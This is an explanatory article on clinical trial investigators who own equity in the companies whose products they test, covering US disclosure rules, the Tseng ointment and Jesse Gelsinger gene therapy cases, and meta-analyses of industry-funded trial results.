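# Investigators holding equity in the companies whose products they test

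## What does it mean for an investigator to own part of the company being tested?

An investigator is a researcher who runs a clinical trial, or one hospital's part of it, to test a new drug or medical device on people before it goes on general sale. Some investigators own equity in the company whose product they are testing. Equity is an ownership share, held as stock, stock options or founder's shares, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Often the investigator invented the product and started the company to develop it. An investigator with equity gets richer if the result is good, sometimes by millions of dollars, and also helps decide how to run the trial, how to read the patients' responses and what to publish.

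American law permits investigators to own shares in the companies whose products they test. Congress, universities and medical journals have argued about the practice since the 1980s, and researchers have compared hundreds of trials to see whether investigators with a stake report more favorable results than those without one. The same question now arises at AI companies, where staff test their employers' models for dangerous abilities while holding shares whose value depends on those models.

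### Who does what in a trial

The sponsor initiates a trial and is responsible for it. The sponsor is often the product's maker, since few others can afford a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised trials in medical journals, cites an estimate of $21.4 million for the median phase 3 trial run by a drug company. Phase 3 trials are the large ones that usually come last before approval. The investigators, led by a principal investigator, enrol patients, give them the treatment and record what happens. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve the plan before anyone enrols. Many trials also have a data monitoring committee, which looks at results as they come in and can advise stopping early. When the company applies to sell the product, the regulator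 reviews the data. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Sponsors usually help run the trials they fund. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 200 trials funded entirely by industry, in which the funder took part in the design of 87% of the trials, the data analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%. So an investigator who owns shares is rarely the only person working on the trial who has a financial stake in its result.

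Suppose a company wants to test an ointment for dry eyes on 200 people. A computer randomly assigns half of them to the ointment and half to a placebo, a lookalike without the drug. The placebo patients are the control group, and they show how much eyes improve over eight weeks without the drug. The main outcome is the measurement used to judge whether the ointment works, perhaps a dryness score that an eye doctor gives each patient at the end. Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received what, and it can apply to the patients, the doctors treating them, the doctor doing the scoring and the statistician. Most studies that count favourable results define one as a statistically significant difference on the main outcome in favour of the tested product, which means a difference larger than chance would usually produce if the product did nothing.

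The trial's protocol, its written plan, is supposed to settle most of this beforehand. The sister guideline for protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), lists 34 items to include, among them the reason for choosing the comparator, the exact outcomes, who will be blinded, who can end the trial and what authority the sponsor has over the analysis and the report. Setting these out early makes it harder to pick the best-looking outcome afterwards.

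Both writing a trial's protocol and following it require judgement. Whoever writes it chooses what to compare the drug with, and a new drug looks better against a placebo than against a good rival drug. The doctor scoring a red eye has to decide between a 2 and a 3, and if the blinding has failed (an ointment can sting or smell), that doctor may know which score would help the company. Somebody also decides whether a borderline patient qualifies for the trial, and whether a patient's liver trouble is an adverse event worth reporting or a coincidence. Later decisions include how to handle patients who dropped out, whether to run unplanned analyses, and how to word the summary, which is as far as most readers will get. Hopewell and colleagues note that published reports frequently leave out harms or describe them incompletely. The room for judgement varies a lot between trials, because it is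 much easier to misjudge whether an eye looks better than whether a patient has died.

### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Studies of investigators' finances treat each trial as one data point and ask how often the product won. The numbers below are invented.

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials whose investigator held equity | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Trials whose investigator held none | 50 | 50 | 100 |

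The risk ratio is one share divided by the other, which here is 80% / 50% = 1.6. "Risk" is the standard term even when the result is good. The odds ratio divides the odds instead. The odds of a favourable result are 80 to 20, or 4, among trials with an equity holder and 50 to 50, or 1, among the others, so the odds ratio is 4. For both measures, a value of 1 means no difference.

The odds ratio of 4 and the risk ratio of 1.6 describe the same table. Favourable results were 1.6 times as frequent, not four times, and confusing the two measures is a common way to exaggerate. The measures nearly agree when the outcome is rare (2 in 100 against 1 in 100 gives a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02), but favourable results are common in published trials, so the two differ widely.

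The ratio is usually reported with a 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the table above, the interval for the odds ratio is about 2.1 to 7.5. With only 20 trials in the same proportions, it would be about 0.55 to 29. Because that range includes 1, chance alone could explain the difference.

### A conflict of interest is a risk

Hopewell and colleagues define a conflict of interest as circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For an investigator, the primary interests are the welfare of the patients and the truth of the result, and shares in the company are a secondary interest. They add that the concept is "not indicative of actual wrongdoing". They borrowed the definition, which David Korn, a pathologist and former chief scientific officer of the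 Association of American Medical Colleges, traced in a 2011 history of the subject to a report by the Institute of Medicine. Korn preferred it to other definitions because it describes a situation and implies nothing about anyone's character.

A founder who tests her own company's drug has a conflict of interest from the first day, even if she then does everything right, so disclosing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The definition also allows for bias that the biased person cannot detect. Korn drew here on behavioural economics, which treats the influence of an interest as largely unconscious, so an honest investigator's good intentions protect against bias less than she may think.

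Korn also argued, as sceptics of this concern often do, that most conflicts in academic medicine have nothing to do with money. Researchers want promotion, grants, prizes and the admiration of colleagues, and they want their patients to get better. Any of these can make them strongly want a positive result. Korn thought such motives might influence faculty members more than the prospect of wealth does, and that may well be right. But shares differ from ambition in that an outsider can put a dollar figure on them and the owner can sell them before the trial begins.

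Financial ties are common. Hopewell and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 trials from 2015 in which 57% had at least one author who declared a financial tie. But the term covers grants, speaking fees, consulting, patents and stock, which reward investigators in very different ways.

### How fees, salaries, royalties and shares pay out

The table shows what five people connected with a trial would receive, depending on its result. The trial tests the only product of a hypothetical small company, which investors would value at $100 million after a good result and $10 million after a bad one. The royalty is based on assumed sales of $15 million a year after a good result and none after a bad one. The options give their holder the right to buy 1% of the company at a price set when it was worth $40 million.

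| Form of payment | After a good result | After a bad result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting fee | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Company salary | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Royalty of 3% of sales | $450,000 a year | $0 | $450,000 a year |
| Options on 1% of the company | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Founder's shares, 30% | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million |

The consultant's fee is the same whatever the trial finds, while the founder's wealth differs by $27 million depending on the result. The founder can also gain without faking anything. A choice that raises the chance of a good result by one percentage point, such as a slightly weaker comparator or a slightly more forgiving score, is worth $270,000 to the founder on average, more than 13 times the consultant's fee.

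An option holder profits if the company's share price rises above the agreed price and doesn't buy if it falls below, so a large failure is no worse for the holder than a small one. Someone who holds only options therefore has reason to favor a gamble that an owner of ordinary shares might refuse.

The zeros in the table simplify slightly. A consultant may hope for another contract next year, and a salaried employee of a company worth $10 million may soon be looking for work. Those interests are real, but smaller and less certain than the founder's. *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), the FDA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, separates payments on much the same basis. It groups equity and royalties as compensation that could be higher after a favourable outcome, and covers retainers and honoraria under another heading.

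The value of a false positive result also depends on when the founder can sell. It may be worth a great deal if the founder can sell before a larger trial repeats the first one, but it is worth little if the founder has to wait, because the later trial will probably expose the error and the shares will fall.

### The eye ointment and the first rules

Scheffer Tseng was a young eye researcher at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a Harvard-affiliated hospital. According to Reason's *Ties That Bind* (2007), Tseng published several articles in 1985 reporting that an ointment containing vitamin A relieved a chronic form of dry eye, then quickly founded a company, Spectra Pharmaceutical Services, to make and distribute it. Tseng and relatives made more than $1 million by selling Spectra stock. Later research found the ointment no better than a placebo.

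Tseng's supervisor and former teacher also owned stock in Spectra. The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Interesting Conflicts* (1988) put Tseng's holding at $3.4 million and that of the supervisor, Kenneth Kenyon, at $340,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Eye Researcher Takes Leave* (1988) reported that Edward Maumenee, who had taught both men at Johns Hopkins, became Spectra's chairman and chief stockholder. It also reported an allegation that Tseng had given nearly 300 patients an ointment not approved for human use. Kenyon gave up the profits after a medical school study found that they were a conflict of interest. Harvard already had rules on such interests, but its president, Derek Bok, said the problem was that nobody had followed the reporting guidelines, so the university did not know that Tseng owned anything.

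How much of this was fraud is less clear than some retellings suggest. *Corrupting Science* (1989), in the advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor, stated as fact that Tseng had used fraudulent data to push up the share price. A year earlier, the Crimson had reported allegations still under investigation by two congressional committees and several medical schools. Reason, which was arguing that such scandals are rare, stressed that the ointment had harmed no one. The undisputed facts are enough to show how the incentive works. Early results looked good, and the shares could be sold before those results were corrected.

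Congress had been holding hearings on scientific misconduct since 1981, and in a few of the cases it examined, the researchers had large financial interests. Hearings under Representative Ted Weiss in 1988 and 1989 drew attention to Tseng's financial interests. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then proposed voluntary guidelines under which the researchers it funded would disclose their holdings and sell any stock in companies whose products they were testing. According to Multinational Monitor, the NIH received more than 700 letters, most leading research universities objected, and a vice president of MIT called the proposal "flawed beyond redemption". Opponents argued that a financial interest gives professors a reason to move discoveries out of the laboratory and into use, and that American biotechnology would lose ground to Japan. By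 December 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, had withdrawn the guidelines.

That was the closest the federal government came in those years to telling investigators to sell their holdings. Korn describes nearly seven years of contentious negotiation before a binding regulation appeared in 1995, and calls the outcome "light-handed". Nobody then had evidence about how large a holding had to be to cause trouble, or which safeguards worked, so the thresholds were partly guesses.

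### Which US rules require disclosure and which forbid

Two federal rules now apply to investigators' equity, and both work by disclosure. Professional guidance and the policies of individual universities can go further.

| Rule | Equity it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service rule, 1995 version | Over $10,000 in value, or over 5% of a company | Disclosure to the investigator's institution |
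| Public Health Service rule since the 2011 revision | Any equity in a private company; in a public one, over $5,000 counting the past year's pay | Disclosure to the institution, with public access to the conflicts it finds |
| FDA rule, 1998 | Any equity in a private sponsor; over $50,000 in a public one | Disclosure to the FDA by the company |
| Medical colleges' guidance | Any significant financial interest in research on people | Presumption that the holder may not do the research |
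| Harvard Medical School policy, as of 2000 | Over $20,000 in public stock | Prohibition, with minor exceptions |

The Public Health Service rule covers research funded by the NIH and its sister agencies. It doesn't cover a trial funded only by a company, unless the university applies the same policy to all research. *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2000), in the Code of Federal Regulations, preserves an earlier version of the rule. That version exempted a holding only if it was small in both dollar value and share of the company, so $8,000 of stock still counted if it amounted to 6% of the company. Investigators had to list only interests that would reasonably appear to be affected by the research, so they were the first to judge whether their own shares qualified.

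The 2011 revision gave that judgement to an official of the institution. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, investigators report every significant interest related to their professional duties at the institution, including those of a spouse and dependent children, and the official decides which ones bear on the study. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research* describes this decision as two steps. The official first decides whether the interest relates to the funded research, and if it does, whether it could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of that research. If both are true, the institution must write a plan to manage the conflict. The regulation's examples of what a plan might include, none of them compulsory, are telling the trial's participants about the shares, appointing an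 independent monitor, changing the study's design, removing the investigator from part of the work and having the investigator sell the shares. The institution must also disclose the investigator's name, the company and the approximate value of the interest to the public, either on a website or within five business days of a request.

The rule's definition of a significant financial interest excludes an investigator's ownership share in the for-profit company that employs him or her. A scientist doing publicly funded research at a start-up therefore does not have to report shares in it.

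The FDA rule covers privately funded trials because it applies to any company that uses a study to seek approval. FDA proposed it in 1994 and issued it in 1998. The company must disclose its investigators' equity, any patent or similar right they hold in the product, any payment that depends on the result, and other payments above $25,000. The $50,000 threshold for equity in public companies applies during the study and for a year afterwards. Equity in private companies has no threshold because there is no market price to measure it against, and a small stake that looks worthless during a trial can be very valuable afterwards.

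The FDA receives the disclosures with the marketing application, after the patients have already been through the trial. It can still protect its own decision by auditing the investigator's data, asking for an analysis of how much that investigator's patients affected the overall result, requesting new independent studies, or refusing to rely on the trial. It also considers the trial's design, and may conclude that one person's shares did not compromise the results if the trial used blinding, objective outcomes and many investigators, most of them without a stake. The company must identify investigators who are its full-time or part-time employees, but it does not have to report their equity, presumably because their interests are obvious.

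The two rules can require different disclosures for the same person. An investigator with $30,000 of stock in a listed drug company has to report it to the university if the NIH funds the study, but the company does not have to report it to the FDA. The same is true of the consultant with the $20,000 fee. Both rules require disclosure of the founder's 30% stake in a private company, but neither stops the founder from running the trial. Neither rule covers shares that the university itself owns.

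Many researchers don't disclose their financial conflicts, at least in journals. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of randomised trials in which 102 of 203 authors on industry-funded trials, and 35 of 115 on other trials, had undeclared financial conflicts.

The Association of American Medical Colleges took a stricter position on research on people, and its concern for participants is understandable after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. According to wording reproduced by the University of Virginia (2024), the association's task force told institutions to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that someone with a significant financial interest in such research may not conduct it. The investigator has to make the case for an exception. The task force said it did not assume that every financial interest endangers participants or the research, but it wanted institutions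 to look closely at each one. This guidance binds investigators only where their institution has adopted it.

Harvard, where Tseng had worked, later adopted some of the strictest rules in the country. By 2000 a committee had spent two years considering whether to relax them, and Harvard Magazine's *Medical Ethics Revisited* reported that the medical school's dean called off the faculty debate and left the limits unchanged. Researchers there could each own up to $20,000 of publicly traded stock in a company whose technology they were studying. A founder with $30 million in stock would have had to sell nearly all of it or let someone else do the study.

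## What happened in the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died?

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) infused an experimental gene therapy into his liver. James Wilson, who developed the therapy, had founded a company with the rights to market his discoveries, and critics of investigators' equity have cited the case ever since. The researchers plainly broke their own safety rules, but it is much harder to show that Wilson's shares had anything to do with what happened.

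### A safety trial in people with mild disease

Gelsinger had too little ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the liver needs to get rid of ammonia, which the body produces when it breaks down protein. Too much ammonia damages the brain and can kill. *The Gelsinger Case*, a textbook chapter by Steinbrook, reports that the disorder affects between one in 40,000 and one in 80,000 people, and that those born without any of the enzyme usually die in infancy. Gelsinger had a milder form because some of his cells carried a normal gene. A low-protein diet and dozens of pills a day mostly kept it under control. In December 1998 he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator, but he recovered with no apparent lasting harm.

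The Penn team wanted to give liver cells a working copy of the OTC gene. Their vector, the virus that carried the gene, was an adenovirus, a type that causes colds. They had deleted two of its genes so that it could not multiply. The phase 1 trial was designed to find a safe dose, not to test whether the treatment worked, so none of the volunteers could expect to benefit. Groups of three or four received the vector through a catheter into the artery that feeds the liver, each group at a higher dose than the one before. The sixth and highest dose, 6 × 10¹¹ virus particles per kilogram of body weight, was 300 times the lowest.

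Steven Raper, a surgeon at Penn, was the principal investigator. His co-principal investigator was Mark Batshaw of Children's National Medical Center in Washington, who had pioneered the standard treatment with diet and drugs. Wilson was the trial's sponsor and a co-investigator.

The researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns, who had the most to gain. They switched to adults with mild disease, an approach recommended by Arthur Caplan, a prominent bioethicist in Wilson's own department. Adults could give proper consent, whereas the parents of a dying baby might agree to anything. It would also be hard to tell the vector's side effects from the disease in a dying baby. But adults who were managing on pills would be taking a serious risk for the benefit of others.

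The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a public panel at the NIH that then had to approve such trials, discussed these objections at length in December 1995. It approved the plan by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. One reviewer would have found the trial more acceptable if it had treated children with life-threatening disease and delivered the vector into a vein. The researchers agreed not to use the liver artery, but the FDA later asked them to return to that route, and nobody told the committee.

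Jesse Gelsinger knew that the trial was meant to help babies, not him, but his father's account suggests that the family had too favorable a view of it. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, Paul Gelsinger recalled a phone call in which one of the lead investigators, the expert on the disorder, told him that the latest patient had become 50% better at excreting ammonia. "We totally dropped our guard," he wrote. Three months after his son's death, he learned that the vector had not worked in any of the patients.

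On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger became the 18th volunteer and the second to receive the highest dose. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced, which had not happened to any of the others. His immune system had reacted violently to the viral vector. Inflammation spread through his body, his blood clotted abnormally and his organs failed. He died 98 hours after the infusion. Pathologists found large amounts of the vector in his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow as well as in his liver.

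### Wilson's stake in Genovo

Wilson had helped found the company, Genovo, in 1992, while at the University of Michigan. Penn recruited him the next year to direct its Institute for Human Gene Therapy. By 1999 Genovo was paying the institute more than $4 million a year, about 20% of its funding according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out U seeking successor* (2000). Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, and Penn owned 3.2%.

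*The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010), by the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson, draws on internal Penn papers that a whistleblower had passed to the family's lawyer. It also quotes Deborah Nelson and Rick Weiss, the Washington Post reporters who investigated the trial. They wrote that James Wilson had twice told Weiss that his company, Genovo, had no interest in the OTC experiment. They then found that Genovo had attracted tens of millions of dollars from companies that wanted ways to deliver genes to the liver and lungs, and that he had called OTC deficiency the perfect disease for testing a liver delivery system. He told Weiss that there must have been a miscommunication. The disorder is too rare to be much of a market, but a vector that worked safely in the liver could have been useful against many diseases.

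Estimates of the value of James Wilson's shares differ widely. In August 2000, eleven months after the death, Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo with its own stock. The Wall Street Journal valued Wilson's part at $13.5 million and Penn's at about $1.4 million, which together imply a price of about $45 million for the whole company. Robin Fretwell Wilson inferred a much higher figure for his shares, $28.5 million to $33 million, from papers dating from when Penn authorised the arrangement. They recorded how many shares he would hold and the terms on which Biogen, a larger biotechnology company, had bought some. James Wilson maintained through his lawyer that he made far less than $13.5 million. That is plausible, since Steinbrook reports that Targeted Genetics stock plummeted.

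The three figures are compatible, because they describe the price an early investor paid, the value on the day of the sale and the money Wilson eventually received. The relevant amount for judging his motives during the trial is the amount he could expect if it succeeded. By August 2000 the trial had ended in disaster and the FDA had closed the institute's other trials, so $13.5 million was the value of the shares after a failure. The higher figure is probably a better guide to what he could expect from a success, though Biogen may have been paying partly for access to the technology.

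### What Penn's committee decided in 1995

Penn knew about the conflict of interest years before Gelsinger enrolled. In December 1994, its technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences, asked the medical school's Conflict of Interest Standing Committee to review Wilson's involvement with Genovo. Penn's guidance, *From the Vice Provost for Research* in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, calls it a "troublesome problem" for the committee when a company pays for research by someone who holds equity in it.

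In February 1995, members asked how Wilson could assure the university that he would not have a conflict of interest when making decisions affecting Genovo, Biogen or his own inventions. They also worried about his influence over how the medical school spent its resources. The draft minutes, but not the final version, also include a question about how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died from a product made or studied at the university.

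The committee also thought that Wilson's research could lead to important medical advances, and it did not try to end the arrangement. Wilson's shares would carry no votes, and he could not sit on Genovo's scientific advisory board. In a June 1995 letter, the vice provost for research also required him to give up his inventor's share of equity and royalties. Two other conditions repeated the existing policy that the proper boards had to approve research on people and animals. According to a teaching case, *Dr Wilson and Genovo Inc*, Penn also set up two committees to monitor his relationship with the company.

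These conditions limited Wilson's control over Genovo more than his potential profit from it, because nonvoting shares rise as much after a good result as voting shares do. Some of the faculty had suggested keeping Wilson out of the crucial decisions in the trials, but he worked on the animal studies, the vector, the trial's design, the changes to its protocol and the analysis of results. Penn said he took no part in recruiting patients, obtaining their consent or treating them.

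### The FDA's findings and the replies

The FDA inspected the institute and closed all its trials in January 2000. Penn replied in February that the team had broken some rules, but that the lapses were minor and had not caused the death. *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*, in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, summarises the 28-page reply. The FDA rejected this defence in March and began proceedings in November to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs. The FDA (2002) set out its most detailed charges in a notice it sent him after considering his written answers.

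Wilson argued that he had been the trial's sponsor and had delegated recruiting and caring for patients. The FDA replied that he had also signed the form that made him an investigator responsible for the whole study, and had attended meetings where the team discussed prospective volunteers.

Gelsinger's ammonia level should have kept him out of the trial. The protocol required a level below 70 micromoles per litre, and the normal range is 15 to 35. He had passed his screening in June with a level of 47, according to a chronology that Helms compiled from press reports for *No Charges Filed*. But his level was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The protocol's first version had set the limit at 50. When the team raised it to 70 in 1997, it left that change off a list of dozens of changes that it gave Penn's review board.

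Penn replied that no scientific evidence linked the ammonia to the death, and that the FDA had not claimed that there was a link. The team had relied partly on the June reading. *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) reported that the team also went ahead because the level had fallen back into the safe range. Wilson told the newspaper that going ahead "wasn't OK", but that nobody had consulted him. He admitted to Scientific American, in *Gene therapy*, that the protocol had not made clear when the ammonia had to be below the limit.

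Gelsinger was also the second person to receive his dose, although Wilson and the FDA had agreed by telephone in 1996 that a man could only be the third. They agreed to this because OTC deficiency tends to make men more fragile than women, and Wilson recorded the agreement in a memo. Penn answered that nothing in Gelsinger's medical chart linked his sex to his death.

Earlier volunteers' side effects should have stopped the trial before it reached Gelsinger. The protocol required a halt if one person had a Grade III (severe) reaction. Two people had Grade III rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, but the trial continued. Penn admitted that it sent the FDA these results months late and continued without the discussion it should have had. But it pointed out that the FDA had held full reports on both patients for more than six months when the agency let the trial proceed to the highest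 dose in August 1999.

That is Penn's best reply, because it means the regulator saw much of the same evidence and let the trial go on. But it covers only those two patients. Nelson and Weiss reported that two later volunteers also had reactions severe enough to require Penn to halt the trial and report them immediately, and that Penn did neither. Wilson told Scientific American that animal studies had led the team to expect this kind of toxicity, and that they had thought it manageable.

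In August 1997 Wilson told Penn's review board that no volunteers had had adverse effects, although each of the first three had had mild or moderate reactions. A year later he reported no significant toxicities, even though one volunteer's liver enzymes had risen to between five and eight times the normal limit. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, he again told the board that there had been no serious adverse effects. Wilson said in his defence that he had sent corrected figures for the earlier patients in later annual reports. The FDA answered that in the meantime the board had relied on the misleading figures while it was responsible for judging whether higher doses were safe.

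The consent form that Gelsinger signed left out illness and death in monkeys. A version that the review board approved in 1995 had disclosed that monkeys died after high doses of a similar virus, but that passage was gone. The team also did not add that a monkey given the trial's own vector developed a dangerous clotting disorder in October 1998, or that researchers had to put down two others, which had received related vectors, within five days.

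Penn replied that the 1998 experiment belonged to a separate study of colorectal cancer, that the animal given the OTC trial's vector had been only mildly ill, and that the dose was about 17 times the highest dose in the human trial. The difference in dose matters, because monkeys given Gelsinger's dose had shown only minor liver toxicity. But that is a better reason to think the trial was safe than to keep the information from volunteers, and by 2001 Wilson accepted that the consent form should have included it. He also conceded that the form never told volunteers not to donate blood, eggs or sperm, although he had confirmed in writing in 1996 that it did. This was a smaller point, but it is hard to attribute to scientific judgement.

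The consent form included a sentence disclosing that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but not how large those interests were. Steinbrook calls such a statement highly unusual for the time. The FDA's 2002 notice contains no charge about money and no mention of Genovo. The agency's rule on investigators' equity would have applied only once a company sought approval to sell the therapy.

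### The settlements

Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000. The defendants included Wilson, Raper, Batshaw, Penn, Genovo and Caplan, and the claims ranged from fraud to assault and battery (Robin Fretwell Wilson, 2009, *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*). The case was settled in November for an undisclosed amount, and nobody accepted responsibility for the death.

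The federal government brought its own case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It alleged that between July 1998 and September 1999 the researchers and their institutions made false statements to the FDA, the review boards and the NIH, which was helping to pay for the work. It also alleged that they failed to obtain proper consent. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reprints the settlement terms announced in February 2005. Penn paid $517,496 and Children's National Medical Center paid $514,622. Both institutions and the three investigators denied the allegations and maintained that they had acted lawfully.

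Wilson agreed not to sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years. For at least three years, he could take part in research on people only after training, in one study at a time and under supervision. A special monitor would oversee any of his animal research that might be relevant to the safety of human volunteers. He also had to lecture and write an article on what he had learned. Raper and Batshaw accepted lighter restrictions for three years.

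### Did Wilson's shares contribute to the death?

The shares contributed to Gelsinger's death only if they changed a decision that affected whether he died. Several decisions could qualify, but each has at least one explanation other than the shares.

| Decision | How it could have helped Genovo's owners | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing adults with mild disease | Healthier volunteers made a clean safety record more likely | Caplan and others recommended it on ethical grounds |
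| Continuing after severe liver reactions | A halt would have delayed the product | The team expected such reactions and thought them manageable |
| Giving review boards incomplete reports | Accurate reports might have led to a halt | Poor procedures and overwork |
| Leaving the monkeys off the consent form | The information might have put volunteers off | The team thought the high doses made the results irrelevant |
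| Infusing Gelsinger despite his ammonia level | The highest-dose group could finish sooner | An unclear rule, applied by colleagues without consulting Wilson |

Almost all the lapses made the trial look safer or kept it moving. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes have had the opposite effect, so the pattern suggests that the team badly wanted to continue. However, the pattern may partly reflect the fact that inspectors look for this kind of lapse, and money was only one possible reason for wanting to continue. Wilson was among the most prominent scientists in his field, and a success would have added to his reputation whether or not he owned shares. Batshaw had spent years treating children with the disorder. If Paul Gelsinger remembers the phone call correctly, Batshaw told the family the most misleading thing they heard, and hope for those children would explain it at least as well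 as money. Steinbrook does not mention Batshaw or Raper owning Genovo shares, though he notes that other current and former Penn employees did.

Late reporting was common in other gene therapy trials too. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) recounts that 691 volunteers in such trials had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had reported only 39 of the cases promptly, as the rules required. Penn's delays are therefore weak evidence that Wilson's shares affected its reporting. The figures don't separate investigators who owned equity from those who didn't, which limits the comparison.

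Wilson's shares also gave him a reason to be careful, since few things could hurt Genovo more than a volunteer's death. But that reason is strong only for someone who thinks a death is likely. An investigator who has persuaded himself that the liver reactions are manageable will think mainly about what he would lose by stopping the trial. So the shares were more likely to make Wilson optimistic about ambiguous results than to make him deliberately gamble with someone's life, and such optimism is hard to detect afterwards.

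It is also unclear which lapses mattered medically. Wilson came to believe that an earlier infection with a similar virus had left Gelsinger with antibodies that made his reaction to the vector far worse. In a 2020 paper listed in Penn Medicine's *James M. Wilson, MD, PhD*, he and two colleagues attributed the lethal inflammation partly to complexes of adenovirus and antibody. If they are right, the high ammonia may have been irrelevant and the reaction very hard to foresee. Even so, Gelsinger would have lived if the trial had stopped for good after the earlier liver reactions, or if a franker consent form had led him to decline to take part.

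Steinbrook concluded there was no evidence that the financial interests were related to the death. Robin Fretwell Wilson, who had far more of Penn's internal papers, found no proof either. She argued that a conflict of interest does not show that anyone's judgement changed, and that proof of such a change will probably never exist after a trial goes wrong unless the investigator confesses. Because the influence can be unconscious, even a confession might not settle the matter, and James Wilson's statement that money played no role in any clinical decision is weak evidence, even if he was sincere.

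She also concluded that stricter limits on equity would not have changed the outcome. Even if Penn had made Wilson sell his shares, the trial might have gone exactly as it did. She favored requiring continuous outside checks on any trial in which an investigator held a stake that large. Such checks would probably have revealed the altered consent form and the departures from the protocol in time to act. They would have worked whatever caused the lapses, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can establish the cause.

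An outside panel appointed by Penn advised in its *Report of Independent Panel* (2000) that equity held by investigators or the university might be unwise even if it had no practical effect, because it leaves trials open to suspicion. The panel also thought it unwise for bioethicists involved in decisions to report to the institute's director or to an investigator. In 2003 Penn barred its clinical investigators from owning any equity in a private company sponsoring their trial, except in compelling circumstances.

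Wilson's required article, *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009), appeared almost ten years after the death. He acknowledged many of the lapses and cited miscommunication, overwork and lack of funding as factors, though not as excuses, but maintained that nobody could have foreseen the fatal reaction. He advised researchers to avoid situations that could create financial conflicts, warning that "perception can quickly become reality". He also argued that scientists who develop a therapy should not test it on people, advice that would have kept him out of the trial even if he had held no equity. In interviews that year he said that he had been naive about how little the field understood, and that he would not have gone ahead if he had asked himself whether the worst possible outcome was acceptable.

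Paul Gelsinger did not regard the article as an apology. He had defended the researchers for months after his son's death. By his own account, he changed his mind at a public meeting in December 1999, when he learned that the therapy had never worked and that the family had not been told everything. He came to believe that Penn's committee had in effect ignored the financial conflicts, and that this had kept everyone involved from seeing the dangers in their own data. "These were not bad men doing evil," he wrote, but he thought ambition and greed had blinded them.

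## How much more often do company-funded trials favour the company's product?

Researchers comparing hundreds of trials have found that company-funded trials favour the company's product roughly 30% more often than other trials do. Such comparisons can show more than the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, because nobody can rerun that trial without Wilson's shares. Most of them, however, sorted trials by who paid for them, not by who owned shares. Any estimate of the effect of equity has to account for funding, because investigators with equity often run trials that the company also pays for. An estimate that ignores this will attribute the effect of the funding to the shares.

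### Why 3.60 and 1.27 are closer than they look

*Scope and Impact of Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) gives the best-known early estimate. It pooled eight articles that compared research with and without company funding, covering 1,140 original studies. Company-funded studies had 3.60 times the odds of reaching a conclusion that favoured industry (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91).

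Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, later published a much larger review of 75 papers, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It found that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The effect did not clearly differ between drug and device studies. For favourable results on harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether company funding made a difference.

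Most of the drop between the 2003 and 2017 headline numbers comes from comparing an odds ratio with a risk ratio. Odds ratios are well above risk ratios for outcomes as common as favourable conclusions, so reading both numbers as "times as often" would wrongly suggest that the problem had nearly vanished. The table converts an odds ratio of 3.60 into shares of trials, depending on how often trials without company funding favour the product.

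| Favourable share, other trials | Favourable share, company-funded trials | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 1.57 |
| 60% | 84% | 1.41 |
| 65% | 87% | 1.34 |
| 70% | 89% | 1.28 |

Bekelman, Li and Gross's odds ratio of 3.60 is for favourable conclusions, so it should be compared with Cochrane's risk ratio for conclusions, 1.34. The two match if 65% of trials without company funding reach a favourable conclusion. The true share may be lower. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study by Djulbegovic and colleagues of 136 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The new treatment beat the standard one in 74% of trials with a for-profit sponsor and 53% of those with a non-profit one, which gives a risk ratio of 1.4 and an odds ratio of 2.5. If 53% were typical, an odds ratio of 3.60 would mean a risk ratio of about 1.5, and the two reviews would still differ somewhat when compared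 on the same measure.

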